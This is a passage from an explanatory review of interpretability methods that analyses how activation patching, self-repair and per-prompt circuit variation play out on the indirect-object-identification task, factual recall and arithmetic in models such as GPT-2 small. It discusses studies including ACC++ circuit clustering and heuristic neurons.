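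In a denoising heatmap, head 9.9 would be the brightest cell and head 5.5 would show almost no effect. In a noising heatmap, heads 8.6 and 5.5 would be the brightest, head 9.9 would rank twelfth, and head 9.6 would appear to harm the task.

The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have a PIE near zero, except for head 0.1 at −0.142. These heads help the model avoid the repeated name. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even when their signal is restored, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. Head 9.9, by contrast, writes the answer almost directly to the output, so restoring its clean activity has an effect even in a corrupted run.

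On the clean prompt, other heads make up for most of the loss of head 9.9. Negative name mover 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but raises it by 0.27 when all three name movers are removed. How much 10.7 lowers the logit difference also depends on S-inhibition, and the reduction is half as large when head 8.6 is removed.

Pairs of heads show the same mixture of dependence and redundancy. In all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, removing either head reduces the other's effect, as expected if one supplies the other's input. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reaches a similar result by testing all 1,024 combinations of ten heads. Induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 7.3 are its strongest case of two heads achieving together what neither achieves alone, while heads with the same role are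 mostly redundant.

Redundancy appears on the Greater-Than task as well as IOI. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, ablating the layer 1 MLP block reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 block reduces it by 0.517. Ablating both reduces it by 1.107, about 0.22 more than the sum of the separate reductions.

The most striking interaction is between the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the model's other 118 heads. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but shift it by 1.08 towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

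On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating all the heads reduced performance less than ablating the circuit alone, but on the other 140 it didn't. So once the circuit is removed, even the direction of these 118 heads' effect varies between prompts.

### How much the effects vary between pairs

Most of the other figures are means, which can hide variation between prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that interaction terms could quantify how much a component's effect depends on the prompt, but they propose this rather than measure it. They do report that the standard deviation of PIE across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads.

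Their confidence intervals contain more information. Each extends 1.96 standard deviations divided by √1000 on either side of the mean, so multiplying its half-width by about 16 gives back the standard deviation across pairs. For head 9.9:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising (PIE) | 2.58 | 1.18 | 0.5 |
| Noising (NIE) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 2.0 |

Noising head 9.9 gives a coefficient of variation of 2.0, as if the head acted on only 20% of prompts. But denoising the same head on the same pairs gives about 0.5, which means it has some effect on at least roughly 80% of them. Noising alone would have made the head look much more specialized than it is.

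Induction head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its noising effect is fairly steady across prompts, with a coefficient of about 0.5, while its denoising effect scatters around a mean close to zero. Which direction is more reliable therefore depends on the head.

INT is the difference between the two effects, so the correlation between them across pairs can be calculated from the three published intervals. For head 9.9 the correlation is about 0.43, which means that the head's effect on a corrupted prompt accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in how much the clean run depends on the head.

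This is a reason to run both noising and denoising on every pair and keep the results, though it doesn't show that the prompts fall into subgroups. If noising effects vary between two groups of prompts but denoising effects don't, it makes sense to look first for a cause in the rest of the model. If both vary, the component's own activity may also differ, which the researcher can check by comparing its attention pattern or output on the two groups.

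### Self-repair

In the toy case, B behaves the same when A is removed. In real models, later components often change what they do after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, or backup behaviour. The effect of noising a component therefore depends on how well the rest of the model compensates on that prompt.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much later layers compensate for an ablated attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's top answer without going through later layers. The researchers ablated one attention layer at a time and compared its direct effect with the change in the direct effects of the layers after it. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the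 loss. Heimersheim and Nanda find this reassuring, because the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible.

If the model restored exactly 70% on every prompt, noising effects would all shrink by the same factor and their coefficient of variation wouldn't change. Layer 23 of 32 came close to this, with compensation accounting for 92% of the variance in how the network changed, but the relation was much weaker in early and late layers. McGrath and colleagues also found that the result on a single prompt varied substantially depending on which prompt supplied the replacement activity, so they averaged over 15 replacements.

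Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They plotted the results for four heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 5,000 individual tokens. On average, later components compensated for the loss of two of these heads, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Another head made a sizeable direct contribution, but this had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head.

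Rushing and Nanda conclude that averaging self-repair over the full distribution "hides a lot of important detail". But they picked the four heads by hand, and ordinary text varies far more than IOI prompts do, so the spread could be smaller on a narrow task.

One of the mechanisms Rushing and Nanda identified can cause this variation without any head or MLP block responding. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and removing it amplifies the rest by 2%. A logit of 15 then falls by about 0.2, while a logit of 5 falls by about 0.4. The measured effect roughly doubles, even though the head contributes the same 0.5 in both cases. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets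 around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as only a rough indication.

The neurons that compensate also change between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with strong self-repair and listed the ten last-layer neurons that compensated most on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. The model may repair itself in different ways on different prompts, or it may use the same mechanism throughout, with different neurons doing the same job for different answers.

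### Which heads compensate in IOI

On IOI, other heads compensate for the removal of the name movers, some by suppressing the correct name less and others by promoting it more. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress once nothing is promoting "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the mean logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

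Vaidyanathan and colleagues give figures for each backup head, and the changes are very uneven. Head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, and the effect of head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly change. The eight changes add up to about 1.06, and heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for four fifths of that total. Gong and colleagues measured a close figure, a rise of 1.11, with another method.

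Keeping every per-prompt effect wouldn't reveal a backup head that stays completely inactive until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant head. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by the increase. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

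### Repair as a fixed response to a varying dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, and that much of its apparent irregularity comes from the ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set those neurons to various levels and measured how later parts of the model responded.

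They express the level as a dose, λ, which is 1 when a neuron keeps its normal activity, 0 when it is halfway between its activities on the two statements, and −1 when it takes the value from the partner statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later part is roughly a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that part. If γ is negative, the part already works against the neuron in the intact model. Removing the neuron's signal removes the opposition, which looks like repair. Of 81 later parts that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

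The same ablation can give different prompts very different doses. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on one statement and 2 on its partner. The midpoint is 4, one unit of λ corresponds to an activity of 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. If the activities are 5 and 3, the midpoint is still 4, but one unit of λ corresponds to an activity of 1, so the dose is −4. Replacing the activity with a dataset average can also give large doses to pairs with a small contrast.

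Differences in dose are a plausible source of variation between prompts, but Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over several hundred pairs per model. A straight line through those averages doesn't show that each prompt follows it, or that differences in dose explain the scatter Rushing and Nanda saw. The relationship also stops being linear beyond λ = −1, where the response levels off. Patching in the partner's activity sets λ to exactly −1 for every pair, so using matched prompts avoids unequal doses, although the absolute size of the change still differs between pairs.

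*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to examine the scatter directly. It splits the compensation on each IOI prompt into the parts due to negative heads subtracting less, other components contributing more, and the final rescaling. When the ten strongest answer-copying heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the negative heads accounted for 0.32 logits of compensation, the other components for 0.51, and the rescaling for about 0.14.

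The only reported figures are means, which vary greatly with model size. After a loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before, while Pythia-12B recovered only about 0.12. Reporting the same calculation for each prompt would show whether a head's noising effect is small on some prompts because the head does little there or because the rest of the model makes up for its loss.

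## Indirect object identification divided into subgroups

Researchers have divided indirect object identification (IOI) prompts by the order of the names, the wording of the sentence, the language, and whether the model answers correctly, then looked for differences inside the model between these groups. In GPT-2 small, the order of the names makes the clearest difference.

The published circuit gives a reason to expect this. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals about the repeated name. The token signal carries the name itself, which makes the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal carries the place where the repeated name first occurred, which makes them avoid that place whatever name is in it. The position signal mattered more. It comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, and giving their output a false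 position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

The name slot to avoid is the second in an ABBA prompt, such as the example about Mary and John at the store, and the first in a BABA prompt. The stronger of the two signals therefore differs systematically between the two orders, even though Wang and colleagues described a single circuit for both.

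### Different features in the same heads

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders on a pair of prompts. The BABA prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the ABBA prompt swapped the first two names. The answer to both prompts is "Mary".

Ge and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as being inside brackets. Each dictionary started with 24,576 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. To find a circuit, they worked backwards from the output and dropped each weak feature as soon as they reached it, so that they would not count the effects earlier features had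 through it.

The two prompts involved the same heads, which largely matched the published circuit, but the features were different. On the BABA prompt, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. "Mary" comes straight after "and", which activates a "Consecutive Entity" feature on "Mary".
2. The second "John" activates an induction feature, which picks up the "and" that followed the first "John".
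3. At the final "to", another feature uses this information to direct attention to a name that follows "and".
4. The name movers attend to the token with the Consecutive Entity feature and copy "Mary".

This can't work on the ABBA prompt, where the name after "and" is "John". Instead, "Mary" activates a "Centered Entity" feature, which marks the first mention of a seemingly important person or object, and the name movers attend to that feature.

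The two routes are asymmetric because heads attend only to the current token and earlier ones. The "and" between the names can affect the model's representation of the second name, but not of the first.

Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous and warn that it may be specific to the inputs they analysed. Two prompts are too few to establish that hundreds of ABBA prompts differ from hundreds of BABA prompts in the same way.

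### Tracing one prompt with ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) compared the two orders on a much larger scale. Its method, ACC++, improves on the earlier attention-causal communication method. ACC++ traces what makes each head attend where it does, and needs only one ordinary run of the model, with no patching or corrupted prompt.

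A head's attention from one token to another depends on a score. If x_d is the residual stream at the token the head attends from, and x_s the residual stream at the token it attends to, then

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where Ω is the head's query-key matrix, which is the same for every prompt. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k:

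score(d, s) = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

A pair raises the score when x_d's component along u_k and x_s's component along v_k have the same sign. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. A softmax converts the scores for all available tokens into attention weights that add up to 1.

ACC++ works as follows:

1. Pick a head and two tokens with high attention between them, such as head 9.9 attending from the final "to" to the answer.
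2. Split the residual stream at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components, which add up to it exactly. Then split each output along the 64 directions u_k. For a head in layer 9, this gives about 7,500 candidate contributions.
3. Estimate how much each contribution matters for the attention weight by averaging gradients between an even spread of attention and the actual one, much as EAP-IG does between two inputs.
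4. Remove the contribution that matters most, recompute the attention weight, and continue down the list until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, go into the circuit.
5. Do the same on the side of the token the head attends to, using the directions v_k. Each removal applies to all the tokens that compete for the head's attention.
6. Where a signal comes from another head, trace that head's attention in the same way, and carry on upstream until no attention remains to be explained.

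The trace begins with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.

For IOI, the threshold is 2.5/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to. This is two and a half times the attention each token would get if the head spread it evenly, or about 0.17 at the fifteenth token. Suppose head 9.9 puts 0.60 of its attention on the answer. If removing the top contribution lowers this to 0.35 and removing the next lowers it to 0.14, the search adds both to the circuit and stops, because 0.14 is below the threshold.

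Franco and colleagues set the threshold by hand after looking at the distribution of attention weights, which bends at around 1.5 to 2.5 times an even share. A lower threshold produces larger circuits, and they leave finding a principled way to choose it to future work. The signals do matter for the task, since removing them changed IOI performance much more than removing random signals did, although it barely altered the residual stream.

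Because ACC++ doesn't compare two prompts, it can detect features that a clean and a corrupted prompt share. For an ABBA prompt with the answer "Justin", it found that five MLP blocks and head 0.8 mark "Justin" as a proper noun, which helps heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to it. Patching in activity from a prompt with a different name would probably miss this, since the other name is a proper noun too. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block's output, so its paths end at MLP blocks.

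### Comparing and clustering the circuits

The English dataset had 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of fifteen sentence templates and two name orders. Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly.

They represented each circuit as a set of pairs, each made up of a connection and a direction. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible connections and 64 directions, so there are 658,944 possible pairs. The distance between two circuits is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of pairs in either circuit that are in both.

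The choice of what to compare makes a large difference. Suppose two circuits both connect head 5.9 to head 8.6 along direction 2, and head 8.6 to head 9.9, but the second connection uses direction 3 in one circuit and direction 7 in the other:

| What the sets contain | Shared items | Items in either set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Connections | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Connections with directions | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |

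Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each prompt in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance. The algorithm uses no information about name order or wording, so any match between the clusters and these properties comes from the circuits themselves.

In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear subdivision by template. In Pythia-160M, they formed more, smaller clusters that followed the wording of the templates, with little sign of a division by name order. In Gemma-2-2B, ABBA and BABA prompts tended to separate, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters mixed both name orders and templates.

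A subgroup that matters in one model may therefore be irrelevant in another, even on the same sentences. All three models process text from left to right, so the asymmetry between the first and second name can't be the whole reason for the split in GPT-2 small.

Circuits in separate clusters can still solve the task in much the same way. Franco and colleagues chose a representative circuit for each cluster, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. They compared the representatives of two templates in Pythia-160M, one in which the two people "were working at the store" and one in which they "were commuting to the station". The circuits were highly similar, but the commuting prompt contains an extra "to". Head 4.5, which handles the repeated name in both prompts, also attends to the repeated "to" in this one. They interpret this extra step as marking the second "to" as the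 one that introduces the recipient.

### What reaches head 9.9

For GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues compared the signals that each head receives in the ABBA and BABA representatives. They summed each head's incoming signals in each representative and measured the cosine similarity of the two totals, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Many signals hardly differed between the two circuits. Head 5.9, for example, received almost the same signals in both. Sometimes different heads played similar roles. For example, the signals into head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely matched those into head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit.

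In both circuits, name mover 9.9 attends from "to" to the correct name. But the signals it receives at "to" had a negative similarity between the two circuits, and the signals at the tokens it attends to had a similarity near zero.

To find out what the signals represent, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the passages of ordinary text that activated it most. The results resemble the features that Ge and colleagues found in their own pair of prompts:

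| | BABA | ABBA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" | "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" |
| Answer | Kelly | Justin |
| Descriptions in Franco and colleagues | "second item in a parallel pair" | "structural or sequence-completing token"; "tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror a preceding element" |
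| Feature on the answer in Ge and colleagues | Consecutive Entity | Centered Entity |

In the BABA circuit, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". The passages that activate this signal most include "IRS-1 and IRS-2" and computer code in which a variable y follows a variable x, so the signal isn't specific to names. Wang and colleagues described head 8.6 as turning attention away from the repeated name, which has the same result as directing attention to the second name when the sentence contains only two.

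Both studies found a specific marker for the second name and a more generic one for the first. Their agreement is more convincing because they split up the activations differently, one with a learned dictionary and the other with directions taken from each head's weights.

The descriptions are less secure. Franco and colleagues tested machine-written descriptions of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small by having a second language model use them to distinguish 20 passages that strongly activated a signal from 20 random ones. Median accuracy was 0.70 (chance is 0.5), and 63% of the signals met their statistical criterion for being interpretable. But a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the descriptions in the ABBA and BABA comparison, so these scores don't directly apply to them. Franco and colleagues call their interpretations "suggestive but not conclusive". The similarity figures don't depend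 on descriptions, but they come from only one representative circuit per cluster.

### Two mechanisms or one rule

Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small has distinct mechanisms for identifying the answer in the two name orders. The position signal suggests a simpler explanation. The model may follow one rule, which is to avoid the place where the repeated name first occurred, the second slot in an ABBA prompt and the first in a BABA prompt. If the signals for "first" and "second" point in roughly opposite directions, head 9.9 would receive opposite signals at "to" even though the rule stayed the same. Name order would then be an input to one mechanism, much like the names.

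The near-zero similarity at the answer is some evidence against this. The attention score multiplies what is at "to" by what is at the answer. If head 9.9 used the same pairs of directions for both orders and the sign at "to" flipped, the sign at the answer would also have to flip for the head to keep attending to it, and the similarity there would be strongly negative. A value near zero suggests that the two orders use at least partly different directions, but it could also arise from adding a flipped signal to one that stays the same, such as the proper-noun signal.

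Swapping the signals at "to" between the two kinds of prompt wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either, because under both, a signal to look for the second item would make head 9.9 attend to the wrong name in an ABBA prompt. Removing the "second item" directions from the head's input on both kinds of prompt would be more informative. This should hurt performance on both if the model follows one rule, but mostly on BABA prompts if it has separate mechanisms.

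### What a heatmap of heads can miss

Under either explanation, a heatmap of heads might not show the difference. Head 9.9 copies the right name in both orders, so patching it can have a similar effect on every prompt.

Keeping the per-prompt effects doesn't solve this problem, because a strip plot shows how much a head matters on each prompt but not what made it attend to the answer. A head with the same effect on all prompts, like the invented Head A, could still receive one signal on half of them and another on the rest. Similar effects across prompts are therefore weak evidence that the prompts share a mechanism.

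The clustering results fit this. Franco and colleagues also represented the circuits as sets of heads and MLP blocks, and as sets of connections without directions. The groups were least distinct with heads and blocks, clearer with connections, and clearest when the connections included directions. The sets of heads and blocks still contained some information about the subgroups, as one would expect if a few heads swap roles between the two orders.

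The model also reuses heads when the prompts are altered. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that circuits for prompts with a repeated indirect object contained every head in the IOI circuit and differed from it only by having extra connections.

A researcher who suspects a hidden division can patch connections instead of whole heads, but even this may not reveal it. In the example with three heads, the connection from 8.6 to 9.9 is present in both circuits and could be equally strong in both, with only the direction of the signal differing.

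### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis on 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four templates and both name orders in each language. They used Gemma-2-2B and the multilingual model mGPT, with a lower threshold of 1.5/d.

Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the circuits formed groups when the comparison included the directions of the signals. In mGPT, they divided first by name order and then, within each order, by language. In Gemma-2-2B, they divided by language but not by name order, which is consistent with the English results, where they did not divide cleanly by order either.

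Circuits for related languages were more alike. For each pair of languages, Franco and colleagues calculated the average distance between the circuits for matching prompts and compared it with published measures of linguistic distance. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with genetic distance, which reflects how closely the languages are related by descent. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

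Four languages make only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. English is also the only non-Romance language of the four, so the contrast between English and the other three could account for much of the correlation.

Some of the grouping by language may be due to sentence structure rather than language itself, because the translations don't correspond word for word. For example, the Spanish prompts have an extra pronoun, "le", before the verb. In Pythia-160M, one extra "to" changed what a head did, so small grammatical differences like this could plausibly separate the circuits.

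### Prompts the model gets wrong

Franco and colleagues didn't trace the prompts that the models answered incorrectly. Two other studies from 2026 compared right and wrong answers in GPT-2 small, but they defined a wrong answer differently.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* counts a prompt as a failure if the first word the model generates isn't the right name. GPT-2 small failed on 61 of 300 prompts. The failure rate hardly differed between the four sentence templates, but it varied greatly with the object changing hands. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the 255 prompts about other objects (7.5%). When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was never below 75%.

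The model may have failed in these cases without confusing the two names, since continuing "John gave the keys to" with "the" would also count as a failure.

The researchers then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on failed prompts. The strongest was a feature with the automatic label "cryptographic keys", whose average activity was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. This suggests a neat story in which the model mistakes door keys for encryption keys and the confusion disrupts the task. Three checks gave it no support:

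- Removing the feature on the 45 prompts about keys didn't restore the right answers. The number of correct answers went from three to two.
- A classifier that used the raw activations predicted failure as well as one that used the 100 strongest features. They scored 0.929 and 0.927, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- The feature ranked first in only one of five random samples of prompts, although the high failure rate for "the keys" appeared in all five.

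Without the prompts about keys, the number of features that differed significantly between failures and successes fell from 146 to 5, partly because far fewer failures remained. Most of the apparent difference between right and wrong answers was due to the difference between keys and the other objects. Any comparison of two subgroups can be misleading in this way if the subgroups also differ in some other property.

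Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, count an error only when the model scores the wrong name above the right one. This happened on 884 of 100,000 prompts, too few to affect an average much. They then tested whether the published circuit makes the same choices as the full model when mean ablation removes the other heads.

The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of its errors. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the right answer. Errors may be easier to flip because the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong, but a gap in agreement remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. The result also depends on the ablation. When they replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from a single prompt with three different names, the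 circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

Next they looked for what the circuit was missing. Restoring selected heads at particular token positions, 63 additions in all, raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a new set of prompts. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20%.

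Much of the computation behind these errors runs through heads that were already in the circuit. With the additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original. Zhang and colleagues patched the change in the S-inhibition heads' output into the input that determines where the original circuit's name movers attend. This patch alone produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The S-inhibition heads and name movers can therefore produce both right and wrong answers, depending on the signals they receive.

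The object also mattered here. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. For 68 of these, the correction disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads. Mean ablation averages away most of the information about a particular object that heads outside the circuit carry, which helps explain why the published circuit answers correctly where the full model fails. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the object misleads the model.

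## Other tasks in which prompts rely on different components

IOI prompts all use much the same kind of sentence, and the correct answer is always a name. Researchers have also found that models use several mechanisms for a single task when recalling facts, doing arithmetic, balancing parentheses, linking people to their belongings, and answering questions in different formats.

Different prompts may rely on different mechanisms, or the effects of several mechanisms may add up on the same prompt. In the first case, a component's mean effect combines strong effects on some prompts with no effect on others, as with the invented Head B. In the second, the mean can describe a steady contribution, as with Head A.

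### Factual recall from several sources at once

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe an additive case. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured what each component adds directly to the logits. They split each head's contribution according to the tokens it attends to, and found four sources of the answer:

- Subject heads attend to "The Colosseum" and promote facts about it, including "Italy" and "Rome".
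- Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and promote many countries, with no preference for Italy.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP blocks at the final token also promote many countries.

The model ranks "Italy" highest because its components promote it both as a fact about the Colosseum and as a country. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components independently promote the right answer, their outputs differ in kind, and they reinforce each other on that answer even if none of them would choose it alone.

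One toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6 using two rules, neither of which can solve the task alone. It adds 1 to "true" for even numbers, 1 to "true" for multiples of 3, and 1.5 to "false" for every number. For 12, "true" wins by 2 to 1.5, while for 8, which is even but not a multiple of 3, "false" wins by 1.5 to 1.

A subject head promotes the same facts about a subject regardless of the question. For example, one such head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Its effect on the logit difference would still vary between questions, because "basketball" is the right answer to a question about Jordan's sport but irrelevant to one about his country.

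Relation heads contribute on every prompt, but patching can miss them. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest ones, performance didn't fall on average, which they take as evidence that these heads don't depend on the subject. A heatmap made by changing only the subject would therefore show almost no effect for them.

The study used only 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, and it didn't measure how much each mechanism matters. It found that the strongest heads differ between relations, and that one head extracts "basketball" but no other sport. In a dataset that mixed questions about sports and capital cities, some heads would therefore contribute on some prompts and not others, even though several mechanisms add up on each prompt.

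### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A model can also complete a fact correctly without knowing it. It might continue "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built separate sets of prompts for these possibilities in GPT-2 XL:

- For exact recall, they chose correct answers about well-known subjects that the model gave consistently when they reworded the question, and excluded prompts with obvious clues.
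- For heuristics, they used invented subjects, which the model can't know about, and kept consistent answers that a clue such as the person's name could explain.
- For guesswork, they kept answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that did not recur consistently across rewordings.

They then repeated the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues popularized. Exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues located stored facts. Guesswork depended more on late layers at the final token, and no position was decisive for heuristics.

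When Saynova and colleagues pooled 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses, the averaged plot again had its main peak at the subject. A sharp peak in a third of the data can remain after averaging with flatter patterns. From the plot alone, a reader would conclude that the model recalls facts at the subject, although 67% of the prompts came from the other two sets.

This may have affected earlier results. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 statements from CounterFact, a widely used dataset by Meng and colleagues. They judged that 510 were likely to involve heuristics and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized. They don't claim this proves the original heatmap was a mixture.

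Blocking the final token's attention to the subject gave a similar contrast. It lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but had little effect for heuristics.

These mechanisms appear to alternate, although the sets also differ in other ways. For example, the heuristic prompts are about invented subjects, and the results changed with how probable the model's answer was. Still, the differences are visible on individual prompts, since a small classifier given only the tracing results could tell the three sets and a fourth set of ordinary text apart with 72% accuracy (chance is 25%).

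### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic combines both patterns. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B. They patched individual neurons in the later MLP layers and kept the 200 in each layer with the highest mean effect, which gave 3,200 neurons for each of the four operators.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active on subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when the result has a particular digit in a particular place, or when both operands are equal. To match neurons to rules automatically, Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that fit a rule with an equal number of prompts on which a neuron responded most strongly. If the two sets shared at least 60% of their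 prompts, they assigned the rule to the neuron. They classified 91% of the neurons this way, some under more than one rule.

Two experiments tied the neurons to particular prompts:

1. For each rule, they silenced all its neurons and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on the others.
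2. For each prompt, they worked out from the numbers alone which rules applied, then silenced neurons assigned to those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they silenced the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

Different prompts therefore activate different sets of neurons, but the effects of several neurons add up on each prompt. This helps explain why silencing one rule's neurons leaves most answers intact. Another reason is that some neurons don't activate on every prompt that fits their rule.

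The model's errors also fit this pattern. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but together those neurons promoted the right answer slightly less.

A mean effect describes such narrow neurons poorly. If both operands run from 0 to 300 and the answer can't be negative, about 9% of subtraction prompts have an answer between 150 and 180. If a neuron helped equally on all of these and did nothing elsewhere, its effect would have a coefficient of variation of about 3.1. Neurons for equal operands are narrower still, since fewer than 1% of subtraction prompts have equal operands. A sample of 100, the number Nikankin and colleagues used for each operator, could easily contain no such prompts.

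The operators also rely on partly different components. Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, but their overlap figures imply a smaller share. They report an average Jaccard similarity of 0.54 between operators, which means that two sets of 3,200 neurons have about 70% of their neurons in common. Probably no more than about 30% of an operator's important neurons are therefore unique to it.

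The difference is clearer among attention heads. The circuits for addition, subtraction and division have six heads each, while the multiplication circuit has twenty, including twelve that are in none of the other circuits. If one of those twelve heads had no effect on the other operators, a heatmap averaged equally over all four would show a quarter of its effect on multiplication.

However, not every change to an arithmetic prompt requires different components. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found no pair of arithmetic variants for which both circuits failed when each was tested on the other variant.

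### Sound and faulty components in balancing parentheses

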